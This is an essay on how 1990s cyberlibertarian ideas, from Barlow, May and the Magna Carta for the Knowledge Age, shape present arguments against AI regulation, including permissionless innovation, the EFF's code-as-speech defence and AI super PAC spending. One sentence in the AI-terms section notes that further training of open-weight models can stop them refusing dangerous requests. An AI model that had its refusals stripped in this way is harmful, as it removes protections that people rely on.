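# How 1990s cyberlibertarian ideas shape current arguments against AI regulation

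## What cyberlibertarianism was, and the AI terms this debate uses

Cyberlibertarianism is the view that digital technology frees individuals and that governments should not, or cannot, regulate it. It took shape in the United States in the early 1990s, much of it around Silicon Valley, as the internet was turning from a research network into a public one. Its proponents included programmers, writers, lawyers and policy advocates. In 1994 the internet linked about 2.2 million computers in 135 countries and was growing by 10 to 15 percent a month. Few laws mentioned it at the time, and cyberlibertarians argued that this should not change.

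Much the same argument now appears in disputes over artificial intelligence. *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025), a history of ideas about technology and freedom, argues that the techno-libertarianism around AI can be fully understood only through its roots in the 1990s. That history alone does little to settle whether the argument is right, because an argument that failed for the internet might hold for AI, or vice versa.

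### The founding texts

Timothy May, an engineer in California, wrote the movement's earliest manifesto, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, in 1988. In it, May (1992) predicted that computers would soon let people talk and trade anonymously. He read it aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted everyone to have strong encryption.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it, and public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange such messages without first meeting to share a secret. If the messages also pass through a chain of relays that hides where each one came from, an outsider can no longer tell who is dealing with whom. Electronic money lets people do business this way as well as chat. May reasoned that a state cannot tax or police dealings it cannot see, so he expected these tools to "alter completely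 the nature of government regulation".

May did not pretend that the results would all be pleasant. He granted that many of the state's worries would be valid, and he listed trade in national secrets, in stolen material and even in assassinations. He simply thought that the worries would not stop anything. This makes the text a forecast more than a plea, and a reader who hates the outcome could still find the forecast correct. (The grand tone was partly a joke. May, in *Cyphernomicon*, a later collection of notes, explained that he had imitated the *Communist Manifesto* for ironic reasons.)

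Eric Hughes, who founded the cypherpunks with May and John Gilmore, gave the group a milder creed six months after that meeting. *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993) defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". It distinguishes a private matter, which a person does not want the whole world to know, from a secret, which a person wants nobody to know. In extracts from Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Hughes wrote that privacy required people to deploy privacy tools together, for the common good. He also deplored regulation of cryptography and doubted its reach. The claim most relevant to AI, in another Elon University extract, is that the cypherpunks did not much care who approved of their programs, because "software can't be destroyed" and nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system.

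The next manifesto came from the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank close to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich. Its four named authors were the technology analyst Esther Dyson, the writer George Gilder, the former Reagan science adviser George Keyworth and the futurist Alvin Toffler. *Magna Carta Analyzed* (Moore, 1995), a long commentary that reached the cypherpunks' mailing list in January 1995, gives the manifesto's date as 22 August 1994.

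In *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, subtitled "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divided history into three waves: farming, mass industry and knowledge. They argued that mass industry suited large bureaucracies because it ran on standard products. The knowledge economy, in their view, is too complex for central planners because knowledge costs almost nothing to copy and people want it customised. They concluded that governments do harm when they apply industrial-age laws to computing. Their main evidence was the personal computer. IBM held more than half of the world computer market in 1980, but start-ups then beat the established companies. They wrote that government "would've had a hard time controlling" the field even if it had been paying attention.

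On this basis, the document demands massive deregulation of telecommunications and computing. But it also calls for considerable government action, including antitrust law to replace price and entry controls, new tax and accounting rules, and clear property rights in cyberspace, which it treats as the most urgent task of information policy. It predicts a government perhaps half the size of the existing one, reached through a burst of government activity "not seen since the New Deal."

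The most famous of the four texts, John Perry Barlow's "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", followed on 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act. *21st anniversary of “A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace”* (Crick, 2017) describes the act as the first significant overhaul of US telecommunications law in more than sixty years. Part of the act, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to put indecent material online where minors could see it. The same statute contained Section 230, which shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. Barlow was a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil-liberties group. He was in Davos for the World Economic Forum when he wrote the declaration as a reply and emailed it to friends.

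In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He made three claims, any of which can be rejected without rejecting the others. First, governments have no right to rule the internet, because just power comes from the consent of the governed and users never gave theirs. Second, governments have no power to rule it, because it lies within no one's borders and contains no bodies to coerce. Anything in it can also be copied and sent at no cost, so border controls will work only for a while. Third, there is no need for governments to rule it, because online communities already keep order through unwritten codes and will deal with wrongs by their own means.

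Barlow also stated a gap in his own argument when he told governments that users would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". Like those bodies, the internet's cables and machines are in physical places that governments rule.

The Declaration spread quickly, and opinion of it has stayed divided. Quartz gave its verdict in the title of its anniversary article, *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*. Boing Boing (2016), a friendlier outlet, wrote on the same anniversary that the text lived on both as inspiration and as a straw man. The straw-man warning is fair, since Barlow himself admitted to "characteristic grandiosity" in his covering email. Refuting him also does not refute, for example, a think-tank paper on telephone regulation.

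### The critics who named it

The movement's names came from its opponents. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), an essay by two media scholars in Britain, described a fusion of San Francisco's bohemian culture with Silicon Valley's high-tech industries. Barbrook and Cameron saw two incompatible hopes in it. Radicals of the 1960s had dreamt of an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship, while the New Right of the 1990s wanted an "electronic marketplace" where everyone could be an entrepreneur. Believers did not have to choose between these hopes because they shared a faith in technological determinism, the idea that technology drives society down a path of its own, and expected technology to deliver whichever future they wanted.

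Barbrook and Cameron also disputed the movement's account of history. They pointed out that the internet depended almost completely on the US federal government for its first twenty years, and that the defence budget had subsidised successive generations of computers. Unpaid hobbyists did much of the remaining work. Dyson and colleagues, by contrast, credited the boom in computing and networks to government having stayed out. Both sides are partly right, because the federal government paid for the network but also left computer networks free of the rules that bound telephone and cable companies. The public funding shows that private enterprise did not build the internet alone, but it does not refute the narrower claim that light regulation helped the internet grow once it existed.

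The word "cyberlibertarian" itself comes from a 1997 essay by Langdon Winner, an American philosopher of technology. Duggan, in *The Intolerable Hypocrisy of Cyberlibertarianism*, an angry and useful blog essay, sets out the four elements that Winner identified:

- technological determinism, with the advice that people must keep up or fall behind;
- radical individualism, which treats inherited institutions as obstacles to personal liberation;
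- free-market economics of the Milton Friedman kind;
- an expectation that all this will produce decentralised, democratic and harmonious communities.

The last element fits poorly with the two before it, and Winner meant readers to notice. But his main charge was about who benefits. *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism* (Fernhout, 2010), a discussion-group post, reproduces long extracts in which Winner accused the cyberlibertarians of confusing the freedom of individuals with the operations of "enormous, profit seeking business firms". His example was the 1994 Magna Carta, in which Dyson and colleagues wrote that the people own cyberspace, then explained that they meant private ownership, then complained that federal policy kept cable and telephone companies from working together. They called making those companies compete "socially elitist". Winner's charge fits that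 passage, but it fits the rest of the document less well, since Dyson and colleagues also wanted antitrust law to police the industry and praised start-ups for humbling IBM.

David Golumbia, an English professor who died in 2023, gave the term its widest meaning in *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024). Its core definition, as quoted in a Publishers Weekly review, is that cyberlibertarians believe digital technology either is or ought to be "beyond the oversight of democratic governments". Golumbia thought these two claims were incompatible. They are at least awkward together, because there is no need to forbid regulation that is impossible, but a person can consistently believe that a law would fail and that attempting it would do damage. The two claims still need different evidence, since one is about whether governments can oversee the technology and the other is about whether they should.

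Golumbia went well beyond the definition by treating cyberlibertarianism as a right-wing habit of speech that people on the left pick up without knowing it. This drew the objection that the label could apply to everyone. *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a hostile review in the journal *Logos*, lists some of his targets: Facebook, Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, Wikipedia, the investor Peter Thiel, and anyone who supports encryption, open-source software or net neutrality. Several of these have fought each other for years. The reviewer complains that Golumbia did not separate large companies from small activist groups, and that he dismissed his subjects' stated beliefs instead of answering them.

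Galloway (2024), a sympathetic reader, had some of the same trouble. In *The Uses of Disorder*, Galloway accepted the central thesis, adding that computer networks moved authority to standards bodies and a few giant companies without ever abolishing it. But Galloway found the label "more labored" for the writer Cory Doctorow or the researcher danah boyd than for Elon Musk or Thiel, and thought many of Golumbia's targets were mainstream liberals. If two reviewers with such different views both have trouble with the label, its definition is probably too wide. A term that covers everyone who supports encryption cannot explain why some of them support AI regulation.

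Galloway also noticed that the book barely discusses AI, and suggested that current AI is cyberlibertarian because it needs enormous amounts of data that its makers treat as free to take. That argument is about copyright and has little bearing on whether a government may license, inspect or ban a model.

### Three strands

The movement can be split into three groups. Civil-liberties advocates, such as the EFF, wanted to protect speech and privacy from the state. Free-market policy writers, whose views the Magna Carta set out, wanted to lift economic regulation. Crypto-anarchists, such as May, expected encryption to put much of life entirely beyond government control. Some people belonged to more than one group, most clearly Barlow, who helped to found the EFF and then wrote a declaration consistent with May's views.

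The 1996 ban on indecent material concerned what minors might receive or see, though a website at the time had few ways of telling a minor from an adult. Barlow's email described the ban polemically, claiming that swearing online could cost $250,000 and that open discussion of abortion was illegal.

A civil-liberties lawyer objects that the ban violates the First Amendment because adults have a right to read indecent material, and because a word as vague as "indecent" will scare people out of lawful conversation about sex or medicine. Civil-liberties groups did sue, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck the indecency provisions down. Parallel's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, an entry in an online museum, gives Barlow's essay some credit for rallying the resistance, although the victory came from a court and a constitution whose government he had just disowned. The lawyer's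 objection leaves the state's authority over the internet intact, and a narrower law might satisfy it.

The free-market analyst objects that every site would have to pay to screen what it carried, which a large company can afford and a start-up cannot. Worried parents could instead buy filtering software or choose a stricter service. Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog with contributors who called themselves cyber-libertarians, generally preferred voluntary marketplace responses to "coerced, top-down, governmental solutions". It conceded that free markets would bring spells of excessive market power, and asked for patience with them. The analyst's objection is much broader than the lawyer's, because it applies equally to price controls on cable television, which have nothing to do with free speech. The free-market position also depends on the state to enforce contracts, property rights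 and antitrust law.

The crypto-anarchist would skip the court and the committee hearing and write better software to make the law irrelevant. Prosecutors can't identify a person who posts through anonymous relays, the crypto-anarchist would argue, and local police have no authority over a server abroad. Of the three objections, this is the only one that a competent agency could refute by enforcing the ban, because the lawyer would still call the ban unconstitutional and the analyst would still call it wasteful.

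The participants knew they disagreed. Mitch Kapor and Jerry Berman of the EFF wanted a national network, "properly constructed and regulated", on which ordinary people could send as much as they received. Dyson and colleagues quoted the plan with some approval, then asked whether it would harm the owners of private networks. May cautioned newcomers that not everyone on the cypherpunks' list was an anarcho-capitalist, since many cared only about privacy and others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

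Common enemies held the strands together. One was the Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption device that would have let officials obtain a key to people's conversations. The EFF opposed it as surveillance, the cypherpunks as sabotage of their tools, and the Magna Carta rejected it as a relic of the industrial age. People who win fights together tend to borrow each other's arguments, and this borrowing has made the strands hard to tell apart since.

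### Three ideas that outlived the movement

Permissionless innovation comes from the free-market strand. It means that, by default, people may build and sell new technology without prior approval, and society deals with harms afterwards. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which a developer must show that a technology is acceptably safe before releasing it. None of the four manifestos uses the phrase "permissionless innovation", but the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce soon gave the policy official backing.

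Civil-liberties lawyers developed the idea of code as speech, the legal claim that publishing software is expression protected by the First Amendment. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made this claim in a 1990s court case over encryption source code. A hint of this idea appears in the Magna Carta, where Dyson and colleagues describe software as "a special form of electronic knowledge".

May, Hughes and Barlow argued that states cannot effectively control digital networks or the software that spreads over them. US export controls on encryption were an early test of this ungovernability claim.

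These ideas are different kinds of statement, though people often use them together as if each supported the others. Permissionless innovation is a recommendation, and it is sound only if harms are small and reversible enough to handle after the fact. Code as speech is an interpretation of the US Constitution, so judges ultimately decide whether it holds, and it has no legal force in China or the European Union. The ungovernability claim is a prediction that events can prove wrong.

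### The AI terms

The AI systems in this debate are programs that get most of their behaviour from training. A developer feeds the system a huge amount of text or other data and has it make predictions, such as the next word in a sentence. A procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce it, repeating this many times. The final numbers are called the model weights. They determine what the model does, and anyone who has them can run the model.

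Weights differ from the source code that Bernstein fought over. A programmer writes source code, and another programmer can read it and learn from it. Nobody writes weights by hand, and a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers with no evident meaning. But people can copy both kinds of file perfectly and send them over any network.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released such models, as has Meta with its Llama series. Many people call these models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private. People usually modify a model by training it a little further on new data, which can teach it specialist vocabulary or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

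With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests and get answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, cut off a customer, and change or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of these things with that copy.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model simply because better ones arrive. Being at the frontier is separate from having open weights, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion in the policy debate.

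Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working together for weeks or months. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer, though the biggest models still need more than an ordinary home computer. Barlow wrote of cyberspace that "there is no matter here", which is fairly close to true of a file of weights but not of compute. The chips come from a small number of factories, and every data centre sits inside some government's borders and draws its electricity from the local grid.

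## How the ideas passed from internet policy to AI policy

Arguments against AI regulation often resemble 1990s arguments about the internet, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove influence. In 2026 Cameron Berg, who runs an AI research nonprofit, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that advanced AI is hard to contain inside a regime built on censorship. The R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* endorsed his essay. Barlow had predicted much the same about the internet in 1996, but Berg could have reached his view independently by seeing how Chinese chatbots avoid political questions.

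Showing influence takes some evidence that the idea was passed on. Three tests can supply it:

- *People and organisations.* Did those who argued about the internet go on to argue about AI?
- *Explicit citation.* Does the AI argument name an earlier text, court case or precedent as its authority?
- *Policy instrument.* Does someone apply to AI a particular legal device from the internet's early years?

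Shared personnel, citations and legal devices can all be misleading evidence that ideas passed from internet policy to AI policy. People change their minds between jobs, and writers add famous names to arguments they had already made. Lawmakers also reuse legal devices out of habit, and federal preemption of state law is far older than the internet. Even where the evidence for a link is strong, the argument might have appeared anyway, because American distrust of regulators predates computers.

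### Adam Thierer and the free-market think tanks

Adam Thierer's career is the most direct link between the two periods. He was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, the think tank that published the Magna Carta in 1994, though he did not co-write the document and led the foundation well after it appeared. He then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and is now a senior fellow at R Street. He has worked on the Magna Carta's theme throughout his career, including in his book *Permissionless Innovation*.

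While Thierer was at Mercatus, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had him on its podcast. On its page for the episode, a16z calls the American internet "perhaps the best example" of permissionless innovation and gives Thierer's explanation that other regions have not matched it because they regulated first and innovated later. The internet is the main evidence here, so if light regulation did not cause the American internet's success, the argument for treating AI the same way loses much of its support.

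Both debates also involved a temporary federal limit on the states. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from placing new taxes on internet access. In 2025 it considered a bill that included a temporary limit on state AI regulation, widely known as the AI moratorium, but the Senate removed the limit. The American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) lists Thierer among the experts who responded to the removal with "howls of derision".

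AEI itself disagreed, arguing that regulation should be technology-neutral and that neither the states nor Congress should therefore regulate AI as such. On that principle, a law against fraud already covers fraud committed with a chatbot, and a single national AI code is as mistaken as fifty state codes. Free-market writers who share Thierer's suspicion of regulation can therefore disagree with him about what Congress should do.

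Thierer passes all three tests, which shows that he carried the idea forward but not that he persuaded Congress.

### The EFF and its encryption precedent

In the 1990s the EFF challenged US export controls on encryption software. By June 2026 the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had shut the models down to comply. Noble and McSherry (2026) criticized the order on the EFF's behalf in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". They cited the EFF's encryption litigation and argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns, though they granted that models also raise new questions.

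The EFF took part in both the internet and AI debates, and it explicitly cites the earlier one in the later one. The government reused a policy instrument from the internet debate, while the EFF reused its defence against it.

The EFF, however, is not against all AI regulation, and accepts that the real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations", provided that the rules are rational and evenhanded. Noble and McSherry objected that the government had singled out one company, Anthropic, while other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme that encouraged developers to submit a model for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. They also suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic because the company had refused to let it use Anthropic's models to kill autonomously or to spy on Americans.

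The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Thierer once worked, used the same legal idea for a broader purpose. After the shutdown, it argued that AI tools are speech because they express their developers' choices and help users express themselves. It also wanted policymakers to rely on existing law as far as possible. Free-market writers are evidently still borrowing from civil-liberties lawyers.

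The cypherpunks left no comparable organisation. Their mailing list lost its original home in November 2001, when John Gilmore, a co-founder of both the list and the EFF, wrote that it had "degenerated" (Rodger, *R.I.P. Cypherpunks*, 2001). Some cypherpunks later took up AI, but nobody speaks for the group on AI policy.

### Marc Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought millions of people onto the web in the mid-1990s, and later co-founded a16z, which invests in AI companies.

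In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued for speeding up technology, especially AI. He claimed that economic growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, so that leaves technology. In his view, markets organise technology best because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and no central planner can collect it. He believed that markets and technology then reinforce each other, with intelligence and energy as the main inputs. Slowing AI would therefore, he argued, cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

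The last step of the argument counts the deaths AI might prevent but not those it might cause. Andreessen never compared the two. He dismissed the risk without estimating its size, listing "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign".

Andreessen's point about scattered knowledge closely matches the Magna Carta's claim that a knowledge economy is too complex for central planners. The idea may have come from the Magna Carta. But Andreessen credited the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom free-market writers were reading long before the internet, so both texts may draw on Hayek instead.

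The manifesto ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" in place of endnotes. The list includes George Gilder, who co-wrote the Magna Carta; Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto, who ran *Wired* in its early years; and Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* helped to connect the Californian counterculture with computing. Barlow, May and Hughes are not on it. Because the list also includes Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, inclusion is evidence of little more than admiration.

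The manifesto fares worst on the policy instrument because it proposes no particular law. It also departs from Barlow in calling for America and its allies to be militarily strong, which seems at odds with the view that governments are obsolete. Andreessen called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and the manifesto's inclusion of "statism" among its enemies makes the denial hard to accept. The firm has not retired the manifesto, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-posted their podcast discussion of it on New Year's Day.

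Another of the patron saints, @BasedBeffJezos, is the account of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic. It is a leading account in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Gizmodo considers "cult" a fair description of the movement and says its central belief is that an accelerating interplay of capitalism and technology will drive social progress.

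The movement gained a presence in Washington through a nonprofit, the Alliance for the Future. Its *About Us* page lists Verdon as a board member and the computer scientist Perry Metzger as chairman, and states the group's purpose as opposing "the escalating panic around AI". Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* describes the group as closely linked to e/acc.

The influence of 1990s ideas is much easier to see in Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025), a submission on the federal government's AI action plan, than in Andreessen's manifesto. The *Response* asked for "permissionless innovation" by name. It cited Google, Microsoft and Amazon as precedents, and said they had prospered because they needed no licence to innovate. It also asked Washington to override state AI laws and leave open-weight models alone. Yet it wanted public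 money too, and suggested that DARPA, the military research agency that funded the internet's forerunner, should support open models.

### The ancestry shared with AI safety

Metzger came out of the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists who ran a mailing list in the 1990s. They discussed life extension, space colonies, artificial intelligence and the politics of cryptography. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, a history of the group, long-time member Giulio Prisco calls Metzger a "staunch, uncompromising Extropian Libertarian". He also quotes the principles written by the group's founder, Max More, which oppose "authoritarian social control" and defend the liberty to experiment. Andreessen's admirers have noticed his resemblance to the Extropians. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith endorses Andreessen's manifesto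 as a welcome burst of "extropian enthusiasm".

The Extropians overlapped with the cypherpunks. In June 1994, Wilson sent the cypherpunks traffic figures for the Extropians' mailing list and joked that it had become quieter since "Tim" left, almost certainly meaning Timothy May (Wilson, 1994, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*). Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who all worked on early forms of digital money, also discussed cryptography with the Extropians.

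But the Extropians' mailing list also included people who went on to found the AI-safety movement. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky has argued for decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and now wants an international halt to its development. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to the danger. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" names Ray Kurzweil, another member of the list, as a "patron saint" and borrows his "Law of Accelerating Returns".

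Being on a mailing list is weak evidence of a person's views, since people join lists to argue. But a group that included both Metzger and Yudkowsky plausibly passed on a belief that AI would transform the world, which both men's camps share. It clearly did not pass on a single position on AI regulation, since the camps draw opposite conclusions from that belief. Someone who rejects the case against regulation because of its libertarian origins would, to be consistent, also have to reject much of the case for it.

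### Whether commercial interest explains it better

A simpler explanation, which does not involve the mailing lists, is that companies want rules that suit them and use whatever ideas help. Oil and drug companies have fought regulation for decades without needing cyberlibertarian ideas.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that favourable policy has become a priority for AI companies and their investors because they stand to make enormous profits and governments are about to decide how to regulate them. The report counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which had already used large election funds to resist regulation.

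Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network is Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry-backed super PACs set out to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

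Andreessen is a donor as well as an author. He and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, says their firm and its founders have given a total of $74 million to the major crypto and AI committees, and notes that the firm has invested in OpenAI.

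The network's full size is uncertain. In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A tracker at Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, shows $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent on 243 election expenditures. Outsiders cannot fully reconcile the figures because one affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

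The donors got less for their money than they hoped. The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier-model safety. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the industry became cautious. Shortly before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election records that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

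White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI committees spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races backed losing candidates. Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) that Brockman had already told OpenAI's staff he had no plans for a second $25 million gift. By early November the network had just over $20 million left. These defeats show that the money's influence is limited, though they reveal little about why the donors gave it.

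AI companies are on both sides, which is a harder problem for the commercial explanation. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

The Alliance for the Future argues that companies that talk about safety want regulatory capture, meaning rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. Some may, but if supporting regulation and opposing it are both signs of self-interest, a company's position alone cannot be evidence of its motive.

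Open-weight models are a better test of whether companies' positions match their business interests, because companies differ in how much they would lose by giving a model away. In this case the positions do match. The AI Alliance, an association that lobbies for open-source AI, had founding co-chairs from IBM and Meta. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, and IBM sells software and services to businesses. Freely available models can lower such companies' costs and undercut rivals that charge for access, whereas a company that depends on selling access to a closed model could lose customers to free substitutes.

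The AI industry's financial interest cannot explain where the ideas came from, though. The EFF was in court over encryption two decades before OpenAI existed. AEI objects to any AI-specific law, federal or state, including the national rulebook that Leading the Future is spending money to promote. It seems most likely that the 1990s supplied the arguments and experienced advocates for them, and that the industry's money now determines which of those arguments voters and legislators hear most often.

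### Whether the origin of an argument matters

Defenders of these ideas reply that their origins and funding do not refute them. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. If fifty different state AI laws would ruin small developers, that would be true even if Marc Andreessen had paid for everything written on the subject. Evidence about compliance costs could settle whether they would.

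The defenders are right when readers can check the premises. Their reply is weaker for claims the public must take on trust, such as a company's private estimate of what a safety test would cost or its account of what an unreleased model can do. In those cases, the speaker's interests are a fair reason to doubt alarming claims as much as reassuring ones. While defending Anthropic in court, the EFF complained that the company had fed public anxiety by initially calling Mythos too dangerous to release.

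Money can also distort an honest debate, because the public hears one side's best points far more often than the other's. This is the core of the Campaign Legal Center's objection, which is about democracy more than AI and would stand even if the donors were right about every bill. The Center proposes changing campaign-finance law to require fuller disclosure of donors, separate super PACs more strictly from candidates, and ultimately end unlimited election spending.

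## Permissionless innovation: the argument and its premises

Under permissionless innovation, an official who wants to keep a new technology off the market has to make the case for stopping it, while under the precautionary principle the company has to make the case for selling it. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, compares the choice to a criminal trial in which innovators are presumed innocent under permissionless innovation and presumed guilty under precaution.

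Comparing permissionless innovation to the presumption of innocence correctly describes who bears the burden of proof, but it makes requiring permission seem more unjust than it is. Courts presume innocence because jailing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and a company that waits three months for a licence suffers no comparable wrong.

Laws still apply under either default. An online shop can open without a licence, but if it takes customers' money and sends nothing, the customers can sue and prosecutors can charge the owner with fraud. Thierer would keep product recalls, consumer-protection law and lawsuits, and he relies on industry standards and companies' fear for their reputations. Barlow told governments to stay out of the internet for good, whereas Thierer wants them to hold back until they have evidence of a problem.

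Many rules fall between permissionless innovation and precaution. A law can require a developer to test a model and publish the results without giving any official the power to block its release. Defenders of permissionless innovation often oppose these duties too, but an argument against licences doesn't automatically apply to them. The United States already takes a precautionary approach to some products, such as drugs, which companies can't sell without approval, so the dispute is about whether AI is more like a drug or a website.

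### The 1997 framework

The idea got its official form on 1 July 1997, when the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president, helped to write it. At the time the administration thought that internet commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and it feared that governments would tax, license or censor the new market before it had grown. It set out five principles:

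- The private sector should lead.
- Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
- Where government has to be involved, it should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment".
- Governments should recognise the internet's unique qualities, including its decentralised design.
- Governments should make online trade easy across borders.

The administration argued mainly that business models had to change as fast as the technology did, so rules were likely to be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if they were written for one particular technology. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of telephone, radio and television regulation would fit the internet.

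President Clinton gave the framework, which was not a statute, some force by directing the heads of departments and agencies to follow its principles in any action on electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The directive did not bind Congress, the courts or the states.

The document is also less libertarian than its reputation. The administration called protection against online fraud an area where "government action is appropriate". It preferred self-regulation on privacy but promised to reconsider if that failed, and it warned that children's data might need government action. In 1998 Congress passed a law that requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The administration also promoted encryption products with recoverable keys, which law-enforcement officials could obtain with legal authority, while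 the EFF and the cypherpunks were fighting such products.

### Thierer's version for AI

Thierer wants AI policy to start from the same principles. He bases his argument on a contrast between technologies that are "born free" and those born in "regulatory captivity". Cable television, satellite and wireless companies had an existing regulator from the start. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could launch a computer or a program without a licence because no agency regulated computing, though general consumer and common law still applied to them.

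Thierer (2024) told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that AI should be born free too. He attacked President Biden's executive order on AI for using the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, to place new demands on AI developers. He asked Congress to work through existing agencies sector by sector, and to regulate what AI systems do rather than how companies build them. The R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, an essay on Magaziner's legacy, goes further by calling for a block on any new AI agency or licensing scheme and placing the burden of proof on whoever opposes a new technology.

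The case rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can foresee the harms of a new technology well enough to regulate it in advance.
2. Society can correct the harms afterwards.
3. Existing law already covers most of them.
4. Light regulation caused American success on the internet.
5. Advance rules entrench large firms.

The premises are not equally important. If some harm is huge and permanent, waiting for it to happen is a bad policy even if light regulation did build the American internet. But a critic who shows that Thierer has the internet's history wrong removes his best evidence without proving that AI needs a licence.

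### Whether anyone can foresee the harms

Experts have a poor record of predicting what technology will do. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Regulators who guess wrong can do lasting damage, because their guess becomes law. Thierer imagines a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that regulated computers in the 1950s. It might well have decided that only room-sized vacuum-tube machines served the public interest, delaying the personal computer by years.

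Thierer's real example is radio spectrum. An economist was ridiculed for proposing spectrum auctions at an FCC hearing in 1959, and the commission kept awarding licences at its own discretion until the 1990s. Nobody knows how much earlier mobile phones would have spread under auctions. Thierer argues that such losses are invisible, so officials rarely have to answer for them. He calls policy based on worst cases "regulation by hypothesis".

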